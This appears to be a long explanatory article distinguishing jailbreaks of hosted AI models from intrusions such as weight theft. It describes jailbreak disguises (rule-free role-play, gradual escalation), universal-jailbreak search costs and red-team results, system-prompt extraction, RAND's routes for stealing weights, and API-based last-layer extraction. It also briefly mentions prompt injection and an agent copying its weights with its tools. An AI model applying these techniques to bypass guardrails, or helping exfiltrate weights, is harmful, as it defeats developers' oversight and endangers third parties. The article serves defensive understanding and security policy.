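# Jailbreaks and intrusions: how bypassing an AI model's guardrails differs from breaking into its weights or servers

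## The parts of a deployed AI system and what protects each

Most people use a large language model, an AI system that writes text in response to text, by sending requests over the internet to machines that belong to its developer or a cloud company. They never have a copy of the model. In a jailbreak, someone with an ordinary account finds wording that gets the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In an intrusion, someone gets into an account, server or file without permission and reads, copies or changes what is there. People call both "hacking", but the difference matters because they do different harm. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get weapon instructions has not touched the customer records, and a thief who copies those records has learned nothing about building weapons.

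The easiest way to see the difference is to follow one request through a hosted model.

### One request, from the account to the tools

A request starts from an account, which holds a name, a history of past conversations, and perhaps payment details. A password or a second login step keeps strangers out. Programmers who build on the model usually reach it with a key instead, a long secret string that their software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can send requests as that customer.

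The next part is the interface, which is either a chat page or an API, the channel through which one program calls another. The operator usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model, before the user's words. Many firms treat this text as a secret, as *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) points out. But the system prompt has to go into the model with the user's question, so often its only protection is that the model has been trained to avoid repeating it. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites experiments in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain models and datasets.

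Many services pass a user's text through an input classifier before it reaches the model. The classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks some of them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained classifiers from a written "constitution" of what the model should and should not answer. According to *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* in Communications of the ACM, Claude will answer questions about mustard but not about mustard gas. The classifier contains little worth stealing, and its purpose is to protect people outside the company who might be harmed by what a customer learns.

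The request now arrives at the inference server, which holds the model's weights and computes the reply. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a guide to the parts of an AI system, rates attacks on the weights as potentially as damaging as attacks on the code of traditional software. The weights are also kept in more than one place. Training leaves checkpoints in local storage, the finished model may go to a repository, and the serving machines need a copy to answer requests. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* attributes model exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems that hold them, to inadequate security in storage or serving infrastructure. The defences are mostly traditional, such as network security and authentication for everyone who uses the machines. A company can use Google's *Risk Self Assessment* to check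 whether its access controls would prevent and detect unauthorised copying of a model, and whether anyone could tamper with one unnoticed.

The weights contain a different kind of protection, the model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers finish a model by fine-tuning it on sample answers and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. Both methods help curb harmful output. The resulting refusals are patterns in the same file as everything else the model has learned, so someone who has the file can train them away.

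An output classifier then checks the reply, and the service stores the conversation. These logs may be the most sensitive part of the path for the user, because they collect private and business secrets, and Qi and colleagues observe that the provider can read them. Access permissions keep other people out, and deleting logs prevents their later theft. Microsoft (2024) also recommends monitoring conversation transcripts for attempted jailbreaks, which can reveal requests that both classifiers missed.

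A model that can search a mailbox, query a database or run code is an agent, and the text it writes can trigger actions. Everything its tools can reach needs protection, and each tool needs its own permissions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, finds that an agent may give a harmless final answer while its planning, memory or tool use remains compromised. A classifier that checks only the reply would miss this. Tools also expose the agent to prompt injection, in which text from strangers contains instructions that override those of the people the agent works for. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* rates prompt injection a greater risk than jailbreaks, because outsiders can use it to reach privileged information.

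### Access rules and guardrails

Passwords, keys and permissions are access rules, which control who may reach each part of the system. Once a user has access, guardrails, also called safeguards, limit what that user may obtain. They include refusal training, classifiers and monitoring.

An access rule makes a comparison, such as whether a password matches the record or whether a name is on the list of people who may open a file. Access rules can fail because people choose bad passwords and software has bugs, but a working rule gives the same result every time, and an engineer can read it. A guardrail relies on behaviour that a model learned from examples. A question about a toxin often doesn't show whether it comes from a student or a poisoner, and as Microsoft notes, the same input to a generative model will not always produce the same output. Mrinank Sharma, who leads safeguards research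 at Anthropic, said that if a jailbreak takes enough work, that deters a lot of people. Access controls also rely on making attacks difficult, but guessing a good cryptographic key is infeasible for anyone, and Sharma did not claim that the classifiers are that hard to bypass.

Microsoft advises assuming that any generative model could be jailbroken and limiting the damage a jailbreak can do. In practice, this means using access rules rather than guardrails to control which data each user can reach. For example, a company assistant might be able to open every employee's salary file, with only a line in the system prompt telling it to show each person their own. A single jailbreak could then expose all the files. If the assistant instead has only the permissions of the person asking, the same jailbreak can expose only that person's own salary.

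### What counts as a jailbreak or an intrusion

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, through the ordinary channel for queries, that is intended to get round restrictions on the model's outputs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is a standard test of how well models resist such attacks. Testers first give the model a hazardous request in plain form, then give it the same request altered by an attack technique, and check whether it responds less safely. By this measure, getting an answer to the plain request is not a jailbreak, because the model had no working guardrail against that request.

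Microsoft wrote in 2024 that one jailbreak technique requires the attacker to already have legitimate access to the model. It said the technique can get the model to do things it is capable of but would otherwise refuse, but does not by itself give the attacker access to another user's data or control of the system.

NIST's glossary defines an *intrusion* as a security event in which an intruder gains, or attempts to gain, unauthorised access to a system or resource.

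Two questions sort most cases. Whose permission did the person exceed? And what did they reach: outputs, weights, or systems and user data?

| What happens | Permission exceeded | What the person reaches | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer words a request so that the model gives instructions it should refuse | The developer's, on what users may obtain | Outputs | Jailbreak |
| A stranger logs in with a stolen password and reads old chats | The account holder's and the provider's | User data | Intrusion |
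| An employee who may run the model, but not copy it, takes a copy home | The employer's | Weights | Intrusion |
| A thief uses a stolen key to send requests, then gets round the refusals | The key holder's, and the developer's | An account, then outputs | Intrusion, then jailbreak |

Both questions are needed because the same act may or may not be an intrusion, depending on who does it and to what. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, lists changing a model's weights as a way of jailbreaking it, alongside prompting. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, a person can change their own copy without breaking into anything. With a closed model, an outsider would first have to get at the file, which is an intrusion whatever they do with the weights afterwards. In the narrower sense, which is more useful here, a jailbreak works through input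 alone.

The word "jailbreaking" invites some of the confusion. TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking?* (2026) traces it to iPhone owners who removed Apple's software restrictions to run unauthorised apps. In both cases, a user gets more out of a product than its maker allows. But iPhone owners changed the software on phones they owned, while the customer of a hosted model owns neither the server nor the weights and alters neither. The LessWrong post *Stop calling it jailbreaking ChatGPT* objects that the metaphor implies a true version of the model behind a lock. It argues that every kind of text the model can produce was available all along, and that a jailbreak prompt only steers the model away from the careful assistant behaviour that training favours. A commenter replied that the phone sense, overcoming limits that somebody placed deliberately, was a perfect fit. The post seems right about the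 mechanism, and the commenter seems right about the usage, which has stuck.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read data. Integrity means that nobody alters data without authority, and that a system does its intended job free of unauthorised manipulation. Availability means that users can reach the service when they need it. Copying chat logs or weights breaks confidentiality, secretly editing the weights breaks integrity, and flooding the server with requests until it stops answering breaks availability. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases its definition of AI security on these properties, and counts the weights and the computing infrastructure among the assets to protect.

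Intrusions fit this scheme easily, but jailbreaks are harder to classify because a jailbreak need not leak a secret, change a file or take the service down. Qi and colleagues treat jailbreaks as integrity violations, because guardrails are part of what the system is supposed to do and the attacker manipulates the input to stop them working. NIST instead added a fourth attacker aim to its taxonomy, "misuse enablement", for circumventing the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use. NIST's classification seems clearer, because the victims of an ordinary integrity violation are often users who trust the output, whereas a jailbreak gives the user what they asked for and any victims are other people.

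NIST's glossary also has a broader definition of intrusion, which covers any set of actions that attempts to compromise integrity, confidentiality or availability. If the view of Qi and colleagues is right, every jailbreak is an intrusion under this definition. The glossary's definition of an incident includes violations of acceptable use policies, so a developer whose terms forbid jailbreaks could truthfully report a security incident when nobody had broken into anything.

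### Safety and security

These disagreements stem from an older one about where AI safety ends and AI security begins. Qi and colleagues distinguish the two by what needs protecting. Safety protects the outside world from harm the system might do, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage. But an enemy who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match, so detecting a deliberate change requires a code that depends on a secret key.

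The two approaches partly agree on how to classify a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues treat a deliberate bypass of a model's filters as a security issue, though they place misuse in general at the intersection of security and safety. Qi and colleagues treat the broken guardrail as a security failure and any harm that follows in the world as a safety failure.

They use that split to answer critics who say that jailbreaks hardly matter because a jailbroken model's information about bombs is naive and impractical. Even if it is, they argue, a critical property of the system has failed, and studying such failures while the harm is moderate prepares developers for more powerful models. This argument gets stronger as models improve. However, every bypass breaks the same property, so deciding which jailbreaks are serious still requires looking at what the user obtained.

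The two fields also measure success differently. Safety training, as Qi and colleagues describe it, reduces how badly a model handles a fixed collection of prohibited requests on average. An adversary looks for the single request the model handles worst. A flaw that ordinary users would trigger once in a million requests barely changes the average, but an attacker who knows where it is can trigger it every time. So a guardrail can be good at preventing accidental harm but poor at stopping attackers, and Qi and colleagues think it is a mistake to dismiss its success against accidents for that reason.

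None of these definitions is generally accepted, as their proponents admit. Qi and colleagues describe the existing ones as inconsistent, with some researchers placing security inside safety and others the reverse. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes the same inconsistency among researchers, policymakers and practitioners, and adds accountability to the three traditional properties. In NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), safety covers undesirable behaviour and security covers adversarial threats and misuse, which would put many jailbreaks under both headings. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that loose use of established safety and security terms gives people false assurance about what checks a system has undergone. Translation adds to the confusion because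 Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues recall that this mattered in nuclear diplomacy, where the United States often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology, because sharing security technology could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

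## What a jailbreak does and what it leaves untouched

To the service, someone who jailbreaks a hosted model looks like any other customer. Only the wording of the request is unusual.

### From the request to the answer

Suppose the customer wants malware, software that damages or spies on other people's computers. The model refuses a plain request, so the customer disguises it. The journalist Kumari describes some common disguises in *Explained*, such as asking the model to play a character who follows no rules, or starting with innocent questions and gradually moving towards the real request.

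The disguised request succeeds only if the input classifier scores it as harmless, the model starts writing instead of refusing, and the output classifier passes the answer. If any of them catches the request on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the user sees a notice and a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If they all miss it, the only result is that the user reads an answer the developer did not want anyone to have.

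A jailbreak leaves the model's weights file unchanged. The server only reads the weights to compute a reply, so the next customer who asks plainly for malware faces the same guardrails. The attacker still has no login to the server, and access rules that the jailbreak did not test still protect other customers' stored chats. Those customers' open sessions are also unaffected, because the model computes each reply from the text of that one conversation. The jailbreak adds only a conversation to the attacker's history and the provider's logs, and the provider may suspend the account because of it.

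This is true of a model that only writes text. If the model has tools with broad permissions, as in the example of the salary files, a jailbreak may also give the attacker access to other people's data.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model family led by GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a test of how much a jailbreak affects a model's performance. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with all blocking switched off. Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced Sol's performance, though it could have confused the model. An attacker who got it past the guardrails would have had nearly the model's full ability.

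### Why guardrails misjudge requests

Developers train a model to follow instructions but refuse some of them. Kumari describes a jailbreak as an attempt to exploit the gap between these two aims. Training examples can show the model when to refuse, but they can't cover every phrasing of a request, so an attacker can keep rewording until one version falls outside what the model learned. The classifiers have the same weakness because they also learned from examples.

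More training should help with strange wording, but it helps much less when the harmful and harmless requests are identical. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers. They range from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, through high-risk and low-risk "dual use" to benign uses such as debugging. Dual use means work that serves both attackers and defenders. Writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, is high-risk dual use. Criminals write exploits, and so do the security testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier given only the text of a request cannot reliably determine either.

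Biology has the same problem. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

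So even a guardrail that interpreted the text perfectly would sometimes make the wrong decision. Developers have responded by adding what is in effect an access rule. In trusted access programmes, they check who a customer is and then loosen some of the guardrails.

OpenAI reports that its monitors for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material in a test set that included borderline cases and conversations its investigators particularly wanted to catch. OpenAI made the set hard on purpose, so these are not the rates for everyday traffic, but they are still relevant because attackers look for hard cases.

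### The safety margin

Because classifiers are unreliable, Anthropic makes them block some requests that are probably harmless. Requests can be placed on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with the classifier drawing a boundary between those it allows and those it blocks. If the boundary sits exactly where harm begins, a small misjudgement can let something harmful through, so Anthropic moves it some way towards the harmless end. This creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin between the boundary and the point where harm becomes a real possibility. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch.

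The margin also determines how much a user gains from a small bypass. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets past the classifier but reaches only the margin, where the output is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a range of them. When Anthropic set out this scheme at the end of June 2026, it placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in the minor category. Anthropic was grading failures of its own product and had an obvious interest in the result.

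Anthropic has not always used the word "jailbreak" so broadly. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on explosives and other sensitive topics from Fable 5, and published what was allegedly its system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. By that standard, a minor jailbreak would hardly count as one. It seems better to use the word broadly and specify the kind of jailbreak, since a guardrail may have failed even if the developer denies that a "true" jailbreak occurred. Anthropic does not consider exposure of the system prompt a cybersecurity risk, and publishes its system prompts itself.

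Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because serious misuse takes many requests. OpenAI expects that getting real help with a cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the effort required would rise exponentially. Suppose a bypass works nine times in ten and one failure ruins the attempt. An attack that takes 50 requests would then succeed about once in 200 attempts. But if the attacker can simply repeat a failed request, the same attack takes about 56 requests. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on failures setting the attacker back, which the company tries to ensure by watching for accounts that keep probing and restricting or suspending them.

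### Capability gain

The danger of a jailbreak depends on its capability gain, not just its breadth. Anthropic defines capability gain, also called uplift, as how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. If a model knows nothing useful about weapons, even a universal jailbreak won't help an attacker build one. The quality of the answers also matters. If a jailbroken model produces twenty attack plans and only one works, the attacker needs the expertise they were hoping to get from the model to pick it out.

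Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker also depends on the strength of the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest hacking test. It tested OpenAI's models without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the test. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, completed it in all 12 runs, at a median cost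 of $168, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. So a jailbreak that removed every cyber guardrail from Sol would probably not have got an attacker through this network, but the same jailbreak on Astra probably would have. A setup error started the models further inside the network than the institute intended, and the institute notes that a real attacker would first have to get in and then avoid the people watching for intruders. These caveats weaken the evidence that Astra could attack a real network more than the evidence that it is stronger than Sol.

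The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, treats capability gain as the most important dimension in its draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. One example in the article is a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it goes down. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds little unless the model does better than those services.

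How much an attacker gains by jailbreaking one company's model depends partly on its competitors' guardrails. If the attacker can get the same help from a rival model that is easier to jailbreak, breaking the better-defended one gains them little. The better-defended model's guardrails then prevent little harm, except where that model can do something the rival cannot.

### How hard universal jailbreaks are to find

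In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its software, which recombines the building blocks of known jailbreaks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and assembled 1,000 attacks at random and another 500 with expert guidance. It ran all of them against each of four models, using harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology.

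| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none | more than $14,000 |

The $58 paid for an attack that worked in every domain tested. On Grok, $24 was enough for an attack that only had to work on cyber requests. Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. Against Gemini, expert-guided attacks produced 231 universal jailbreaks and random attacks produced 18, even though there were twice as many random attacks.

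The last two costs in the table are lower bounds, unlike the first two. FAR.AI found no jailbreak in those cases, so it calculated the $14,000 figure from a failed search. All four figures describe how hard it is to search with FAR.AI's software, not the price anyone would pay for a jailbreak. FAR.AI also recorded only whether the guardrails gave way. It did not assess how useful the answers would have been to an attacker, so the test shows which guardrails are weak but not how much capability an attacker gains by bypassing them.

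The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the same models, seem to show the opposite. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of them kept working throughout long tasks in which the model worked on finding and exploiting software flaws, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact.

The two results are compatible because the testers had different information and used different attacks. The institute's staff could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks Sol's answers and the exact wording of the policy it applies, and they saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged each attempt. This let them work out why an attack had failed and change it. OpenAI says real attackers would not have this information. FAR.AI used attacks built from public techniques and left more complex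 adaptive attacks out of this first version. The timing also differed. The institute reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds, and OpenAI worked to fix those it was told about before launch. FAR.AI published nearly three weeks after the launch.

The results suggest that universal jailbreaks of Sol existed and that mixing well-known techniques was a poor way to find them. A few hours of an expert's time costs much less than $14,000, so that figure is not a minimum for a skilled attacker. Nobody has shown how long the institute's experts would have needed without their inside view of the system, but OpenAI reports that the institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

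The institute also broke GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, with a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem then prevented the institute from checking whether OpenAI's fix worked. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Davies reported that his team had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. He also found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted jailbreaks, which suggests that better guardrails come from engineering work, not simply from greater capability.

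*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* measures how much known techniques raise the share of unsafe answers on average. Across 264 hazardous requests, eight open-weight models and eleven techniques, the share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. This is small compared with FAR.AI's results, but an average can hide a single technique that works nearly every time. The average also combines very different models. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The automated judges also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The benchmark covers only eight models and no multi-message attacks, so it is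 better evidence that disguises work on small models than that large ones resist them.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, ran a test that was closer to ordinary use. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes how the office's investigators covertly asked consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help planning violent attacks. All four refused at first. The investigators then used familiar kinds of jailbreak, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. The office published the results in November 2026, but the models dated from that spring.

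Newer models are still vulnerable to jailbreaks. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". So resistance can get worse from one model to the next, even at a company that spends heavily on it. The security firm Gray Swan, whose tracker of AI hazards includes GPT-6.2 Astra and other recent models, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

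### How developers repair a jailbreak

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can train a classifier to recognise the technique and install the new version on its own servers without changing the model's weights. The update applies to every customer's next request, and customers don't have to download anything. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5 that led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained and installed a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

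To make such a repair, a developer first needs to know what the attacker did. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data from Fable, citing jailbreak research as one reason, and admits that the policy hurts it with customers. Keeping the logs also gives an intruder more to steal.

OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks before anyone reports them. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks while the guardrails were running. After OpenAI strengthened the guardrails, the model solved none with that jailbreak. That result covers only one attack, and a classifier trained on one disguise may still miss another. Correcting a faulty line of code, by contrast, can often rule out a whole class of attacks.

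Stricter safeguards also affect people with legitimate requests. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they can get in the way of ordinary users. If a developer only moves the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, catching more harmful requests always means blocking more harmless ones.

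A more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the change had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Someone asking about their lab results should now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use, still go to the weaker model.

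All of these repairs depend on the developer controlling the servers. Someone running their own copy of the weights can leave out the classifiers, and the developer can't update that copy.

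## What the theft of model weights does

A thief who has copied a model's weights can run the model on any suitable machines they own or rent, without using the developer's service, so the developer never sees the requests.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the fullest public study of the problem. To use a stolen model, a thief needs computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights belong to, and might be able to work that out from the weights. Training the model from scratch costs far more. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

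The half-cent figure applies only to someone with suitable hardware. A large model won't fit on a home computer, so the file is worth more to a company or a government than to a hobbyist. But a hobbyist can rent a server or pass the file to someone who has one.

The classifiers remain on the developer's servers, so they don't screen the thief's conversations. The developer has no record of those conversations and no account to suspend, and the thief can make many failed jailbreak attempts without anyone noticing.

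Someone who steals a model's weights also gets its refusals, but can train them away with far less computing than the original training took. A thief could skip this retraining by stealing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the public model's guardrails. Researchers inside AI companies often test such versions, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

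A stolen copy can also help with jailbreaks. The thief can test disguised requests on it in private until one works, then use that request on the public service, where the classifiers would be the only defense it hadn't been tested against.

### Why the developer cannot undo it

A new classifier, like the one Anthropic installed for Fable 5, has no effect on a stolen copy. The developer can fix the security flaw the thief used to prevent another theft, but that doesn't undo the first. Stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does to the original, unlike a stolen password, which stops working once its owner changes it. A court might order the thief to delete the file, but nobody could prove that the last copy was gone.

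The theft is permanent, but the stolen copy loses value over time because it gets no updates and newer models eventually outperform it.

### Why a chat cannot leak the weights

A prompt can't get a model to recite its own weights, because the server never puts them into the text that the model reads. A model asked for its weights can only make up plausible numbers, much as a person could only guess at the strengths of the connections in their own brain.

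Even a model that could somehow reproduce its weights could not get them out through its replies. If it had a trillion parameters and wrote each as a single token, at 100 tokens a second, it would take about 317 years to write them all. At RAND's price per token, this would cost up to $5 million.

In some cases, a prompt can lead to weight theft through the software around the model. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes "prompt-triggered code execution", in which a prompt causes the machine to run the attacker's code. A prompt could also get an agent with access to the weights file to copy it with its tools. In both cases the prompt is the first step of an intrusion, and the weights are taken as a file rather than in the model's replies. RAND leaves out prompt injection that does not lead to running code, because it is less likely to be part of a weight theft.

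### How long the copying takes

The time needed to send a model's weights over a network follows from their size and the speed of the connection:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at one gigabit per second, and about nine days at ten megabits per second.

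Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, but some large open-weight models give an idea of the range. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The table compares it with a million words of chat, at about six bytes a word, and with the largest version of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023.

| What leaves the network | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
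|---|---|---|---|
| A million words of chat | 6 MB | 0.05 seconds | 5 seconds |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters at two bytes each | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| One trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 26 days |

This difference in size lets developers hinder theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A server that writes 10,000 words a second for all its customers sends out only about half a megabit per second, so the developer could cap outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second without customers noticing. A thief would then need nine days to send out a terabyte, and in that time someone might notice a steady stream of data going to an unfamiliar address. RAND also expects the size of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, to make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

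The cap has to apply to the combined network traffic leaving the building. If a hundred servers each had their own ten-megabit cap, a thief who controlled all of them could send a different piece of the file from each and finish in 2.2 hours. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat worse. And a cap on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte.

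The cap is useless against jailbreaks. Instructions for making a nerve agent take up no more space than a cooking recipe, so a developer cannot tell the two apart by measuring traffic. The cap also does not protect a company's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 follow-up on the methods behind advanced models, notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them.

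### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. The methods include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing staff, compromising suppliers and breaking into the building. RAND found evidence that attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though mostly against other kinds of target. Some cost very little, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

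RAND then sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says they range from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced nation-state operations. The third class is a mix that includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible it would be for each class to use each route against an average technology company. By their ratings, eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones.

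The five security levels correspond to these classes, so a company at level 3 should be able to protect its weights from the third class of attacker but not from the fourth or fifth. RAND places each protective measure at the lowest level where an attacker could plausibly use the route that the measure blocks. A government can therefore decide which attackers a model needs protection from and then look up what that requires. However, the ratings are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. SecurityWeek reported RAND's warning that current methods are unlikely to secure complex future models that have to interact with the internet.

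No leading developer appears to have said publicly in 2026 which of RAND's levels it has reached. In its follow-up, RAND says only that the measures at the lower levels resemble industry best practice, which most frontier developers ["might already be implementing"](RAND).

The lower security levels would not stop a determined state. In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Alper's Reuters story, carried in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

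### Recovering part of a model through ordinary queries

Text replies do not contain the weights, but other data a service returns can reveal a few of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models using only the API.

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, 4,096 internal numbers produce 32,000 scores. So after an attacker has collected the scores for 4,096 different prompts, the scores for any new prompt will be a combination of those already collected. The attacker can find the length of the internal list, known as the model's width, by counting how many sets of scores are independent. They can then use standard matrix algebra to recover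 the last layer itself, apart from a transformation that the scores leave undetermined. OpenAI's and Google's APIs had options for programmers that revealed enough to reconstruct the full lists of scores, although the APIs did not return those lists directly.

The attack cost under $20 for each of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and revealed their widths, 1,024 and 2,048. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found only the width, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

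They had recovered only a small part of each model. The last layer holds about 2% of the parameters in the smallest LLaMA (131 million of 7 billion) and 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and the earlier layers are much harder to recover because they affect the scores only through many further steps. Carlini and colleagues explain that the known methods for making exact copies of whole networks do not scale to commercial language models.

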